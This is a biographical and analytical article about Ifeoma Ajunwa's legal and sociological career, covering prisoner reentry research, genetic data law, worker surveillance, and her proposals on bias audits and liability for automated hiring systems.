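# Ifeoma Ajunwa: Education, Academic Career and the Turn to AI at Work

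## Law school, legal practice and a sociology doctorate, 1999–2017

Ifeoma Ajunwa is a Nigerian-American lawyer and sociologist who studies how employers use data and artificial intelligence to hire, monitor and manage workers. According to her American Law Institute member profile, *Professor Ifeoma Ajunwa*, she is the Asa Griggs Candler Professor of Law at Emory University in Atlanta, where she founded and directs the AI and Future of Work Program. Cambridge University Press published her book *The Quantified Worker* in 2023.

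Ajunwa was an undergraduate at the University of California, Davis, from 1999 to 2003. Her October 2021 curriculum vitae lists a B.A. in political science and sociology, with departmental honors in sociology and an Outstanding Senior Award (Ajunwa, 2021). She was also a McNair Scholar, part of a federal program that prepares students from low-income or underrepresented backgrounds for doctoral study.

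Before starting her doctorate, Ajunwa earned a law degree (J.D.) from the University of San Francisco in 2007. Her American Law Institute profile puts "J.D." after her name but omits San Francisco from her list of schools, so a reader could easily mistake the Yale master's degree she earned much later for her only legal education. At San Francisco she edited the *Intellectual Property Law Bulletin*, was on the staff of the *Journal of Law and Social Challenges*, and was a teaching assistant in contracts, civil procedure and property. The Arthur Zief, Jr. merit scholarship helped pay for two of her years there. The American Association of University Women gave her a Selected Professions Fellowship for 2006–2007, one of 25 awarded nationwide that year by her count, and a human rights fellowship covered her travel to speak at the United Nations Human Rights Council in 2007.

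That same year she worked as a legal consultant for Tilleke & Gibbins, a multinational law firm. California admitted her to the bar in December 2007 and New York in June 2008. From 2008 to 2010 she practiced business and intellectual property law in San Francisco, and this record includes no criminal or employment law.

In 2010, already a lawyer, she began graduate study in sociology at Columbia University on a Paul F. Lazarsfeld Fellowship, which paid full tuition and a stipend for five years. She received an M.Phil. in 2012, a degree Columbia gives doctoral students who have finished everything except the dissertation. Her smaller awards included a travel grant to present her research at the American Sociological Association in 2013 and a National Science Foundation grant for doctoral research in 2015. She received her Ph.D. in 2017. She had begun teaching law before finishing the doctorate,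 as a visiting teaching fellow at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland in 2013 and as an assistant professor at the University of the District of Columbia from 2014.

### The dissertation

In *Brokering Freedom*, Ajunwa (2017) traces the dissertation to a lecture she heard in her first year at Columbia. The speaker described how American prisons had become a revolving door for Black and Latino men. Ajunwa had had little contact with criminal law in her own practice. She took pages of notes and afterwards found one question underlined: "What about the women?" She also credits a conversation with the sociologist Alondra Nelson for the idea.

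Ajunwa's advisor was Josh Whitford, a Columbia sociologist. In her acknowledgements, she names Gil Eyal, Frank Pasquale, Damon Phillips and Adam Reich as the other committee members, but her later CV omits Reich and Pasquale, a law professor known for writing about secret algorithms. She also thanks Kate Crawford, danah boyd and Jason Schultz as mentors, all of whom work on technology and data. This is an unusual group for a study of former prisoners, and it suggests that her interests had already begun to broaden by the time she finished.

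The study is about a reentry organization. Such organizations, often publicly funded charities, help people leaving prison return to society and to work. According to figures Ajunwa cites, more than 630,000 people a year were leaving American prisons and other correctional institutions, and many reentry organizations had formed to help them. She read the mission statements of organizations in ten states and repeatedly found the assumption that former prisoners fail because they lack contacts and know-how, and that an organization can supply both. She called this the "brokerage metaphor." She mainly asked how adopting the metaphor affects an organization. She also asked whether the answer differs for women, and whether the metaphor describes the barriers that former prisoners actually face.

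The metaphor is Ajunwa's own, but the idea of brokerage comes from the sociologist Mario Small. In *Unanticipated Gains* (2009), Small studied mothers who used childcare centers. Besides childcare, the mothers gained friends, some trust in one another and links to other agencies. Brokerage is Small's term for the process by which an organization connects a person to other people, other organizations and the resources they offer. These include social capital (useful connections) and cultural capital, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the knowledge, manners and credentials that a society rewards. Ajunwa saw one large difference between the childcare centers, which mostly brokered by accident, and a reentry organization, which brokers on purpose and raises money by promising to do so.

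Ajunwa chose Cleveland partly because of Ohio's low recidivism rate, the share of released prisoners who return to prison. It was 27.1 percent in 2014, compared with 44 percent nationally, though she notes that some observers attribute this to leniency in revoking parole. The organization belonged to the charitable arm of a Protestant church and was funded by private foundations and, through the county, by the Second Chance Act, a federal law that funds reentry programs. Ajunwa distinguished it from a halfway house because its clients came voluntarily, while many halfway house residents are under court order.

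Ajunwa did fieldwork for 16 months, from January 2013 to May 2014. She attended weekly meetings, rode along with a caseworker, interviewed 18 women and 23 men who had been in prison and six of the organization's eight caseworkers, and spoke to a county official who handled the funding. She met many clients in their homes or in fast food restaurants, away from the staff, because she worried that they might feel obliged to praise the organization. She did not try to measure whether the organization reduced reoffending, and says that one case cannot represent the whole field. She also did not treat race as a variable, since nearly all the clients were Black and she had no group to compare them with.

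### What brokerage could not do

Much of what Ajunwa saw fits the metaphor well enough. The caseworker she followed, whom she calls Sam, had gone to prison at 15 and served 25 years. He met men at the prison gate with toiletries and sometimes a change of clothes, then drove them to get a birth certificate and a state identification card, which they needed to apply for work or benefits. He warned them about the look a clerk might give a voucher from a reentry program. For job hunting, he took them to Goodwill for a suit and told them to ask for the head of human resources by name. Clients told Ajunwa that this help mattered a great deal, and she believed them.

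Ajunwa objects that the metaphor places the whole problem in the client. A client with a suit and a résumé can still face the collateral consequences of conviction, which are legal penalties outside the sentence itself, such as exclusion from certain licensed professions, public housing or federal student aid. Governments impose these penalties and also pay reentry organizations to help people get past them, which Ajunwa regards as the central paradox of the arrangement. The staff she met knew about the barriers and taught clients to work around them, but their job did not include lobbying to remove them.

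The organization lost its funding for work in the county jail when a large mental health provider underbid it. The director of the women's program doubted that the provider could keep serving the women after release, because it relied mostly on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, which most of the women did not have. Ajunwa argues that an organization in that position will broker whatever its funders like to see, whether or not its clients need it.

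She also found that the metaphor understates how much the clients helped each other. One woman was sleeping in her brother's garage, so the welfare system did not count her as homeless. Another client told her how to get a letter stating that she was, and she said her food stamps then came through in hours instead of the weeks she had expected. No staff member had arranged this help. Such help is also at odds with the common parole rule against contact with other offenders, which assumes that former prisoners in a group will mostly teach one another crime. Several people told Ajunwa that the group was what kept them away from crime. Others valued being somewhere nobody held their record against them.

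Ajunwa heard a harsher view of such organizations from a client, who complained that if the members ever straightened out their lives, the staff would lose their jobs. Some sociologists go further and treat the reentry field as a way of hiding the damage that government policy does. Ajunwa thinks this goes too far. A society that imprisons people needs somebody to help them back, and she did not see how abolishing the helpers would improve matters. Her concluding chapter is nonetheless titled "The Disservice of a Brokerage Metaphor," and one of its sections calls for "direct interventions" instead. Her forty-one interviews at one site can show that brokerage leaves a good deal out, but not that another approach would work better.

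### Women and neutral rules

In the chapter on women, Ajunwa returns to the question she underlined at the lecture. Most research on life after prison had covered only men. As Ajunwa read its admission practices, the program she studied put men first and then took only the neediest women. The director described turning away a woman who had lost a federal job, reasoning that she had means and could go elsewhere. A caseworker said that men in prison had long lines of visitors, while women had few and often lost their children to foster care. Staff also spoke of histories of abuse, which were not addressed by parole plans built around a diploma, a job and a place to live.

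Only the women told Ajunwa about being shamed by officials and employers, though she acknowledges that the men may have been unwilling to admit it to a female interviewer.

Her legal argument is that rules can burden women more than men even if they never mention sex. By her figures, nearly 80 percent of women in prison were there for drug or nonviolent property offenses, and a drug conviction brings some of the heaviest collateral penalties. She had published a different version of the chapter in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2015 as "The Modern Day Scarlet Letter," named after the badge of shame in Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel.

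The doctrine behind this is disparate impact, which comes up throughout her later work. In American discrimination law, it covers employment practices that look neutral but disproportionately exclude a protected group and are not justified by the job. For example, a warehouse might refuse to hire anyone with a criminal record. The rule doesn't mention race, and the owner may never have thought about race. But if 30 of every 100 Black applicants have a record and 10 of every 100 white applicants do, the rule lets through 70% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. A rejected Black applicant who shows this gap does not have to prove that the owner meant to discriminate. The owner then has to show that the job really requires the rule. That would be easier for a bank that refuses to let a convicted embezzler handle cash than for a warehouse that rejects anyone with a record.

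The Supreme Court established this principle for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which Ajunwa cites. She adds that people who complain of unequal effects without proof of intent have a much harder time in court. They have the hardest time when they challenge government rules under the Constitution, because the Court requires proof of intent in those cases. The principle therefore helps a woman denied public housing less than one denied a warehouse job.

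Ajunwa describes an experiment on criminal records and hiring by the sociologist Devah Pager, who sent out matched pairs of men with invented résumés and gave one man in each pair a criminal record. White applicants without a record got twice as many callbacks as white applicants with one. Among Black applicants the ratio was three to one. Ajunwa also follows the "ban the box" campaign, named after the box on job applications that asks about convictions. By 2015, 45 cities and counties had removed the question from their own job applications, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, had sued BMW Manufacturing and Dollar General over their hiring practices.

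The dissertation discusses software only briefly. After describing Sam's advice about suits and handshakes, Ajunwa calls online job applications "the bane of the formerly incarcerated job seeker." She writes that the programs increasingly screen out people with convictions and lack a human manager's discretion, so a manager may never see the form of an applicant who truthfully discloses a conviction. If so, most of what Sam had brokered was wasted. She faults the organization for having no answer to this problem.

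In the passage, which is about a page long, she names no product and cites no study. The software she describes simply rejects applicants who tick a box, without scoring or ranking anyone. Her interviews give the point some support. One man without a computer went to the library to fill in applications and said that his felony record changed everything. The director of the women's program told clients to speak to a manager before handing in a form, because a form with the box ticked is easy to throw away. Online applicants have no manager to speak to. Ajunwa later said that these interviews led her to study automated hiring. The page is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence of when she had the idea, because she finished her fieldwork in 2014 and submitted the dissertation in 2017, after she had begun to publish on employers' use of data.

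## First law teaching post and the turn to data about workers, 2014–2017

After her visiting fellowship at Case Western Reserve in 2013, Ajunwa spent a year as a fellow at Columbia Law School's Center for Intersectionality and Social Policy Studies, which studies how race, sex and other sources of disadvantage combine. In 2014 she became an assistant professor at the law school of the University of the District of Columbia (UDC), the public university of Washington, D.C. First-year students chose her as best professor in 2016, and the school gave her its Outstanding Professor Award in 2017.

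She also worked with three research organizations outside her law school. As a graduate student, she was an intern at Microsoft Research. The internship is not on her 2021 CV, but she said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Ifeoma Ajunwa on the Quantified Worker*, that she wrote a paper on workplace surveillance during it. Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, listed her as an affiliate in 2016. Its founder, danah boyd, is one of the mentors Ajunwa thanks in her dissertation. For 2016–2017, she was a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society while keeping her post at UDC.

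### Genetic information

In "Genetic Testing Meets Big Data" (2014), Ajunwa used tort law, which covers civil wrongs, and contract law to examine the harm that leaked genetic test results can cause. Testing for a predisposition to breast cancer or Alzheimer's disease had become easy, and breaches of health databases were common. She also wanted genetic discrimination redefined to stress negative treatment and account for personalized medicine. A definition based only on different treatment would also include a doctor choosing a drug to suit a patient's genes.

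In her next article, *Genetic Data and Civil Rights* (2016), Ajunwa argues that Congress should allow disparate impact claims under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. The act bars employers from requesting, buying or using genetic information in employment decisions. But section 208 rules out disparate impact claims and leaves it to a study commission to advise Congress on whether to allow them later.

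One of Ajunwa's examples is Pamela Fink, a Connecticut woman who chose a double mastectomy after a test found that she carried BRCA2, a mutated gene linked to breast cancer. Fink said that she received her first bad review the day before her reconstructive surgery. Her employer then fired her. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the company had discriminated against her because of her genes, and eventually settled. If a company instead dismissed everyone who took more than six weeks of medical leave in a year, the rule would not mention genes, but it would disproportionately affect carriers who have preventive surgery. With a disparate impact clause, a dismissed carrier could identify the rule and show that it caused a gap between carriers and other staff. She would not have to prove that anyone meant to punish her for her genes.

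Ajunwa gives four reasons for the change:

- **Precedent.** Congress allowed such claims for race, sex and disability, and in 2005 the Supreme Court read them into the age discrimination law.
- **Intent.** The EEOC had already decided that an employer can break GINA by acquiring genetic information without meaning to.
- **Access.** The number of genetic tests on the market rose from 1,680 in 2008 to 2,886 in 2012, and researchers had managed to put names to nearly fifty people from supposedly anonymous genetic data.
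- **Race.** A genetic rule can exclude people by race without mentioning it. The Air Force Academy forced out Stephen Pullens, a Black former state champion hurdler, because he carried the sickle cell gene, although he said he had never had trouble at high altitude.

The argument from precedent is the strongest. The argument from intent is weaker, because an employer can remove a question about family history from a form but can't easily find out how a leave policy affects carriers of a gene when the same law forbids it to ask who they are. A plaintiff would also have trouble getting this data.

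Ajunwa also treats the rise in complaints to the EEOC, from 201 in 2010 to 333 in 2013, as a sign that discrimination was growing. The number was unchanged in 2014. A complaint is only an allegation, and part of the rise may have come from people learning that they could complain, since only 16 percent of Americans in a 2011 survey she cites knew the law existed. Ajunwa instead suspects, based on the survey, that much discrimination went unreported.

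Critics had asked whom the law was supposed to protect, since everybody has genetic flaws. Ajunwa answers that nearly everybody also grows old, yet Congress protected workers over forty and the Court allowed disparate impact claims on their behalf. In her view, the important fact is that an employer rejected someone over an illness the person did not have. She expects employers to object too, and replies that they could still defend a rule as a business necessity. A stronger objection is that Congress considered disparate impact claims for genetic discrimination and excluded them. She takes the study commission as evidence that Congress knew how little it understood about genetic discrimination in 2008. That is plausible, but a legislator could equally have voted for a commission to postpone the question.

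One case in the article had little to do with predicting disease. After someone left feces around a workplace, the employer demanded DNA samples from workers to find out who it was. Two of them sued under GINA and won about $2.2 million in the first case under the law to reach trial. Ajunwa took the verdict as a sign that GINA was beginning to cover more than the harms Congress had in mind. Areheart and Roberts, two law professors whose earlier criticisms she answers in the article, later went further and argued that the statute's unappreciated value was in protecting employees' privacy.

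### Criminal records

"The Modern Day Scarlet Letter" (2015), published between the two genetics articles, is a version of her dissertation chapter on women and the penalties that follow a conviction. It draws on the same idea of disparate impact as the GINA proposal. She also wrote about both subjects for newspapers. In March 2015 she warned in the *New York Times* that online genetic databases could not guarantee anonymity, and in a *Washington Examiner* article that November she urged colleges to stop asking applicants about criminal records.

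### Wellness programs

Ajunwa moved from genes to health data in general with "Health and Big Data" (2016), written with Kate Crawford and J. Ford. The article proposes an ethical framework for companies that collect health information through workplace wellness programs, which employers run to help staff lose weight, stop smoking or otherwise stay healthy. She and Crawford returned to these programs in "Limitless Worker Surveillance" (2017), written with Jason Schultz, a clinical law professor at New York University. The paper reports that 99 percent of large American firms offered at least one such program in 2013.

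The programs are supposed to be voluntary, but the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, let employers offer rewards worth up to 30 percent of the cost of a worker's coverage, or 50 percent with government approval. The EEOC had sued several companies over how they treated workers who declined. At Orion Energy Systems, a woman who refused to take part had to pay her entire insurance premium. Flambeau, a manufacturer, canceled an employee's insurance because he had not completed its medical tests and questionnaire.

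Some programs also hand out fitness trackers. Because the employer owns the tracker, in the authors' reading it can look at the data without asking. Vendors that analyze employee data could tell which prescription drugs people took and when they stopped filling birth control prescriptions. A worker who joined to lose weight might also reveal to her employer that she was likely to be expensive to insure, and the law did not clearly protect many obese workers from losing their jobs over it. According to an abstract on the blog Private Law Theory, a later article by Ajunwa and Forrest Briscoe still described consent to genetic testing in these programs as "murky."

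### "Limitless Worker Surveillance"

The 2017 article, published in the *California Law Review*, covers more than wellness programs. Ajunwa and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft Research New York funded her initial research for it. Yammer, one of the workplace platforms they discuss, is a Microsoft product.

The authors argue that cost and technology used to limit how closely an employer could watch people. Henry Ford timed workers with a stopwatch and sent investigators to their homes, but the investigators could not be everywhere. By 2009 the delivery company UPS was fitting its trucks with about 200 sensors to record speeds, stops and much else. Within four years it was handling 1.4 million more packages a day with a thousand fewer drivers, and the authors report that many drivers broke safety rules to keep up. Monitoring also continued outside work. A California executive alleged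 that she deleted an app called Xora from her company phone because it tracked her outside working hours, and that her employer fired her for doing so.

They found no federal law that directly limits any of this. The Wiretap Act forbids intercepting messages in transit without consent, but an employer can read them once a server has stored them. Other statutes forbid unauthorized access to stored messages or to computers, but the employer usually owns the computers. Discrimination law helps in some cases. A manager who watches which employees pray at break time to find out their religion might break the law, but one who watches everybody all day probably would not.

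State laws varied. California made it a misdemeanor to track a person's location electronically without consent, while only Delaware and Connecticut required employers to tell staff about electronic tracking. Even where the law requires consent, that consent means little because most American workers are employed at will. Their employers can dismiss them without giving a reason, so a worker who refuses monitoring can lose the job.

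The article proposes three possible federal statutes. A general privacy law on the European model would cover everyone's data, in and out of work. The authors doubt it would help much, because such laws rely on notice and consent, and an employer could describe almost any monitoring as work-related. They think an Employee Privacy Protection Act is more promising. It would limit monitoring to workplaces and work tasks and ban apps from tracking people off duty. Workers could not waive these protections, just as they cannot agree to work for less than the minimum wage. The narrowest proposal, an Employee Health Information Privacy Act, would extend medical privacy rules to data from wellness programs and work-issued devices. Employers and vendors could not sell the data without the worker's permission, and workers who left could have their data destroyed.

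This last proposal again depends on consent, and a worker who can't freely refuse a tracker probably can't freely refuse to let the company sell the results. The Employee Privacy Protection Act avoids that problem but would seem not to restrict the sensors in UPS trucks, since they record people doing their jobs. It would also need a definition of "workplace" that fits people who work at home, and the authors cite remote work as one reason monitoring had spread.

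They do address the freedom of contract objection, which holds that the law shouldn't stop a worker from accepting monitoring in exchange for a job, especially if the technology might make work better. They reply that contract law already refuses to enforce agreements obtained by undue influence, and that workers could still buy tracking products for themselves. I think the comparison with the minimum wage is a better answer than undue influence, because courts do not normally cancel a contract merely because one side needed it more.

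In November 2017, Matt Bodie reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of short reviews by legal scholars, and called it an important contribution. He also noticed that the article spends little time on why surveillance is harmful and mostly assumes that it is. It does describe stress and injuries among closely monitored workers, but it treats the loss of privacy as a harm in itself and offers little to persuade an employer who doubts that.

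### Testimony to the EEOC

On October 13, 2016, the EEOC held a public meeting in Washington on "big data" in employment. Ajunwa was on the EEOC's list of panelists, which also included a workforce scientist from the company hiQ Labs, a Stanford professor of organizational behavior and a lawyer from Littler, a firm that represents employers.

Ajunwa told the commissioners that her testimony came largely from her papers on worker privacy, "with an emphasis on health law and genetic discrimination." She worried that data brokers could acquire and sell the data employers collected about their staff, with few legal limits on its use. Health and genetic information might then end up in the analytics employers were beginning to use, which she thought went against the spirit of GINA and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Littler (2016) reported that the Commission gave no sign of planning guidance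 or other action on the subject.

### Her account of the change, and the dates

In 2023 Ajunwa told Hendrix that her book *The Quantified Worker* had come out of her dissertation "in a very tangential way." She said that interviewing former prisoners "tipped me off" to the spread of automated hiring and its potential for discrimination. She decided to investigate after starting on the tenure track, the probationary period before a permanent appointment.

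It isn't clear which job she meant. She started at UDC in 2014, but none of the law review articles she published there is mainly about automated hiring. Cornell, where she moved in 2017, fits better. She won a $20,000 grant that year for a project called "Hiring Platforms," and she told Hendrix that the book had taken about six years, which would mean she started it around 2017. But by then three years had passed since her last interviews in Cleveland, and she may well have had the idea much earlier. One hint is that her CV lists a mention in an August 2016 *Guardian* article called "Is an Algorithm Any Less Racist Than a Human?"

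Her work on genetic data began before the interviews. In a note to "Genetic Data and Civil Rights," Ajunwa says she presented an earlier version at a Law and Society Association conference in San Francisco. Her CV lists only one such conference there, in 2011, and her fieldwork began in January 2013. So she was probably thinking about what employers might do with people's data before she met any of the reentry organization's clients. The same note thanks Alondra Nelson, the sociologist she also credits with helping to inspire the dissertation.

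These papers lead fairly directly to surveillance. Wellness programs collect family medical histories, which GINA covers, and data on weight, sleep and exercise, which it mostly does not. The surveillance article cites her GINA proposal and treats the act as an early attempt to give genetic information the kind of protection the article seeks for other sensitive data. A draft by Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz (2016) is dated March 10, 2016, seven months before the EEOC meeting and at least a year before she received her doctorate.

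This is consistent with what she told Hendrix. She credited the prison interviews only with the work on automated hiring, and connected the surveillance paper with her time at Microsoft. She did not mention the genetics articles in that answer, though she had first come to the subject of employers and data through them. Genetics still featured in her May 2017 talk at the Berkman Klein Center, "The Quantified Worker." The announcement invited people to apply to an imaginary company, Futurecorp, by sending a résumé, a list of references and a genetic profile.

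## Cornell and the research on automated hiring, 2017–2020

In 2017 Ajunwa moved to Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, as an assistant professor of employment and labor law. Her post was in the School of Industrial and Labor Relations, which is separate from Cornell's law school and covers the study of work, including unions, personnel management and labor economics. Her CV lists her as an associated member of the law school's faculty from 2017 to 2020. Cornell granted her tenure on May 22, 2020, and promoted her to associate professor.

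Ajunwa also continued to work on her earlier subject. She sat on the advisory board of Cornell's Prison Education Program, and in 2018 she and the law professor Angela Onwuachi-Willig published an article on discrimination against former prisoners in the labor market.

### Awards and grants

In 2018 the Association of American Law Schools gave Ajunwa its Derrick A. Bell Award, named after the first Black professor to get tenure at Harvard Law School. The award honors junior law teachers who have contributed to legal education, the legal system or social justice.

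Ajunwa's largest grant of the period was a $526,877 CAREER award from the National Science Foundation, which gives these awards to junior faculty who combine research with teaching. The grant ran from 2019 to 2024 and funded work on the development, design and ethics of hiring algorithms.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, gave Ajunwa and Forrest Briscoe $414,944 for 2019–2022 to work out how employers that use genetic data in wellness programs should reduce the risks of privacy violations and discrimination. This was nearly as much as the funding for her work on automated hiring. Cornell's Institute for the Social Sciences also gave $150,000 to a team project on algorithms, big data and inequality.

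### "Platforms at Work"

The sociological part of the hiring project is "Platforms at Work" (2019), which Ajunwa wrote with Daniel Greene. They used 135 archival documents to trace how hiring platforms developed between 1990 and 2006, looking at what the makers advertised and what the software let employers do. As Ajunwa (2020) summarizes in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, the makers promised a neutral process in place of messy human decisions, but one of them, Unicru, told customers in its manuals to "clone your best people" by picking out the employees with the highest sales. If a store's best sellers were mostly young white men, this method would lead it to look for more young white men.

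Documents like these are good evidence of what companies sold, but they can't show whom the software rejected. The authors also looked at the top twenty private employers in the Fortune 500, most of them retailers. They found that people had to apply online for these companies' retail jobs and that software sorted the applications first. Ajunwa had complained of this in her dissertation without citing a study, and she now had one to cite.

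### How software reproduces bias

"The Paradox of Automation," published in the *Cardozo Law Review*, is Ajunwa's main legal article from these years. She opens with a counterexample to the belief that taking people out of hiring also removes their prejudices. Amazon engineers in Edinburgh built 500 models that searched past candidates' résumés for about 50,000 terms. Within a year they noticed that the system favored men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out graduates of two women's colleges, probably because most of the résumés it was trained on were men's.

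That story came out in October 2018, but Ajunwa seems to have started the article much earlier. A repository citation for it carries the date March 10, 2016, the same date as the draft of "Limitless Worker Surveillance." If that is when she first posted it, she was writing about automated hiring while at UDC, more than a year before she moved to Cornell. The 2016 draft of the hiring article may have been quite different from the published version.

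She describes several ways bias enters automated hiring. In the simplest, a neutral fact stands in for a protected trait. Women leave work more often than men to look after children or elderly parents, so software that marks down applicants for gaps in employment will reject more women.

Software can also find patterns that have nothing to do with job performance. Ajunwa imagines a company that trains a program on the résumés of its ten best workers, who all happen to be men and rock climbers. The program would then rate male rock climbers as good workers. She also cites a real case from the employment lawyer Mark Girouard. One of his clients was considering a résumé-screening tool, but decided not to use it after an audit found that the tool's two best predictors of job performance were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

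An employer might also use software to hide deliberate discrimination. It could choose data it knows to be incomplete, let the software exclude the people it wanted to exclude, and then blame the statistics. Ajunwa, building on work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, calls this "data-laundering." She gives no example of an employer doing this, though an employer that hid it successfully would be hard to identify.

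Some people never see a job advertisement because of how it is targeted. Reporters from ProPublica bought housing advertisements on Facebook that excluded African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers, among others. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit complained about another Facebook feature, "Lookalike Audiences," which took an employer's list of current workers and showed its advertisement to users who resembled them. In March 2019 Facebook agreed in a settlement to stop advertisers from targeting job advertisements by age, gender or race.

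### Why she blames the law

Ajunwa disagrees with the many researchers who treat bias in automated hiring as an engineering problem and look for a fairer algorithm. She argues that somebody still has to decide what the software learns from and what counts as a good worker. She compares hiring software to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside.

In the United States, employers make those decisions with little legal restriction. Ajunwa cites a study by the law professors Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab, who found that plaintiffs in employment discrimination cases won less often than other plaintiffs and were more likely to have their victories overturned on appeal. Employers may also choose people for "cultural fit," which can mean almost anything. In one survey, 60 percent of recruiters gave it the top rating for importance, and only previous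 experience scored higher. A manager who prefers people like himself affects only the applicants he meets, but if a company builds his preference into its hiring software, it affects everyone who applies.

Ajunwa therefore wants the law to require that every criterion in hiring software help show whether a person can do the job. Employers now have to defend a criterion only after an applicant has shown disparate impact, but her rule would apply from the start. It would prohibit using lacrosse and most versions of cultural fit as criteria, though it might still allow employers to consider gaps in employment if they could show that the gaps predicted performance.

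The main court case Ajunwa cites on cultural fit supports her argument less than she suggests. A Utah school district did not renew the contract of Natay, a Native American teacher. Her principal had told her that she was "geographically, racially, culturally, and socially out of place." Natay lost, although the appeals court accepted that the principal had shown discrimination. It ruled against her because the superintendent had made the final decision and she could not show that he had merely approved the principal's wishes. The ruling is generous to the employer, but the judges did not endorse cultural fit as a reason to dismiss somebody.

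The Amazon case is also difficult for her argument, because the direct cause of the tool's bias was the men's résumés it was trained on. Deference to employers explains why a company can use a biased tool without much fear of losing in court, but it explains less well how the tool became biased.

### Discrimination per se

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, lets a rejected applicant sue by proving that the employer meant to discriminate or by showing disparate impact with statistics. Employers rarely leave written proof of intent, and they hold the statistics. Ajunwa proposes a third claim, "discrimination per se."

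She takes the idea from negligence per se, a rule in the law of accidents. In an 1889 Minnesota case, a drugstore clerk sold a customer poison without the warning label that state law required, and the customer died after swallowing it. Because the legislature had imposed a duty to protect customers, breaking it was enough to establish negligence, and the court did not need a long inquiry into whether the sale had been careless.

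Suppose a retailer's software marks down gaps in employment and rejects a woman who spent three years caring for her father. Under Ajunwa's proposal, she could get a hearing even without an incriminating email or figures on other applicants, though she might still lose. She could argue that using employment gaps as a stand-in for sex was so egregious that it amounted to discrimination per se. If the court agreed, the retailer would have to show that its practice did not discriminate. If the retailer had willfully failed to audit and correct the software, the court could also infer an intent to discriminate.

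Ajunwa answers two objections. The first is that nobody would know which practices counted, since she sets no test and leaves the matter to judges. She replies that courts work out every new doctrine this way and still disagree about what statistics prove disparate impact. That is true, but it doesn't much help an employer choosing software this year. The second objection is the burden on employers. She points out that they already have to supervise human managers and that they save money by automating. This is a better answer, since an employer that can afford the software can usually afford to check it.

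The comparison to the poison case has a further difficulty. Minnesota had specified exactly what druggists must do, while Title VII prohibits employers from discriminating but does not mention audits. Ajunwa accepts this and writes that intent can be inferred if the law first makes audits mandatory, so the doctrine depends on a second reform.

She also proposes holding the hiring platforms themselves accountable. She calls such a platform a *tertius bifrons*, or "two-faced third," because it appears to serve both applicants and employers but works for itself and the employer, who can customize it. She also explained the term in the LPE Project's *The Algorithmic Capture of Employment and the Tertius Bifrons*. In her view, a platform should owe applicants a duty of loyalty in how it uses their information. She would also treat some platforms as credit reporting agencies, which have to show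 people what is in their files, so that applicants could find out what the employer had seen.

### Audits and the four-fifths rule

Ajunwa sets out the missing reform in a companion article, *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021), which she was already citing as forthcoming while at Cornell. The article opens with two stories, based on real experiences, of applicants whose attempts to apply may leave no record with the employer. A mother applying for a shop job enters the hours when her children are at school, but the form keeps returning an error until she gives up. A man of 53 finds that the menu for his college graduation year goes back only to 2000.

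She then describes people who did sue. Warren Gladden, who is Black, said that NASA's Resumix software had passed him over because of his race and age. NASA testified that the program did not consider either, and the court dismissed his case for lack of evidence. Alireza Vazirabadi told Denver Health on its form that he was over forty and spoke Farsi. The hospital hired two younger people, and the court called his claim conjecture. The courts may have been right about both men, but Ajunwa argues that neither had any way to find out, and companies can often refuse to reveal how the software works by calling it a trade secret.

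The usual first test for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline that compares the share of each group that an employer selects. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, federal agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose 200 men and 100 women start an application, and the software passes 60 men and 18 women to a recruiter. The rates are:

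- Men: 60 ÷ 200 = 30 percent
- Women: 18 ÷ 100 = 18 percent
- Women's rate compared with men's: 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6

The software fails because the women's pass rate is only 0.6 of the men's, below the required 0.8. It would have had to pass at least 24 women. Suppose, though, that 40 of the women had given up because the form would not accept school hours, and that the system kept no record of them. The employer's data would then show 60 women applying and 18 passing, or 30 percent, the same rate as the men. This is why Ajunwa insists that employers keep unfinished and unsuccessful applications. She faults the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2019, for not requiring such records.

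Ajunwa's first proposal is that large employers regularly audit their own hiring results, as banks audit their own operations. These audits require applicants' race, sex and age, which employers usually should not see before deciding whom to hire. Paper application forms used to have a tear-off sheet for these details, and Ajunwa proposes an electronic version. Applicants would have to fill it in, and the software would hide it from recruiters until they had made their decision. The employer would delete the data after a set time and face steep penalties for selling it.

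Her second proposal is an outside audit, which employers would have to repeat periodically. Lawyers working with software engineers or data scientists would check the hiring system, and an employer that passed could display a "Fair Automated Hiring Mark" on its job advertisements. She models the scheme on LEED, the certificate for environmentally friendly buildings. The EEOC could run it, but Ajunwa worries about political interference. She notes that in 2017 the agency's new acting chair suspended a rule that would have made employers report pay by race and gender.

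Private certifiers have a conflict of interest because the companies they certify pay them. Ajunwa acknowledges this but replies that job applicants could expose a meaningless certificate. This seems optimistic, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software scored her. In Ajunwa's own example, HireVue, which sells automated video interviews, hired an outside auditor that examined only its ready-made tests for early-career candidates and not the custom tests it builds for particular clients. She writes that this audit may be the best argument against third-party auditing, but she still welcomes it as a first step and calls for common standards.

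She also wants unions to bargain over what data hiring software may use. Unions normally bargain for people who already have jobs, but she argues that falling membership gives them a reason to take an interest in applicants.

### Whether software makes bias easier to find

The main objection to Ajunwa's view is that software may be easier to hold to account than people. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors argued this in "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" (2018). A manager may not know why he preferred one candidate, or may not admit it. With software, an investigator can examine the data it learned from and what it was supposed to predict, then change one fact about an applicant and run it again. This works only if the company keeps the records and hands them over.

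Two of Ajunwa's own examples support the objection. An audit found the Jared problem before the client used the tool, and nobody could have run the same test on a recruiter's intuition. In a footnote on Amazon, she calls it ironic that the system showed the gender gap "in concrete numbers," which meant discrimination law could potentially address it.

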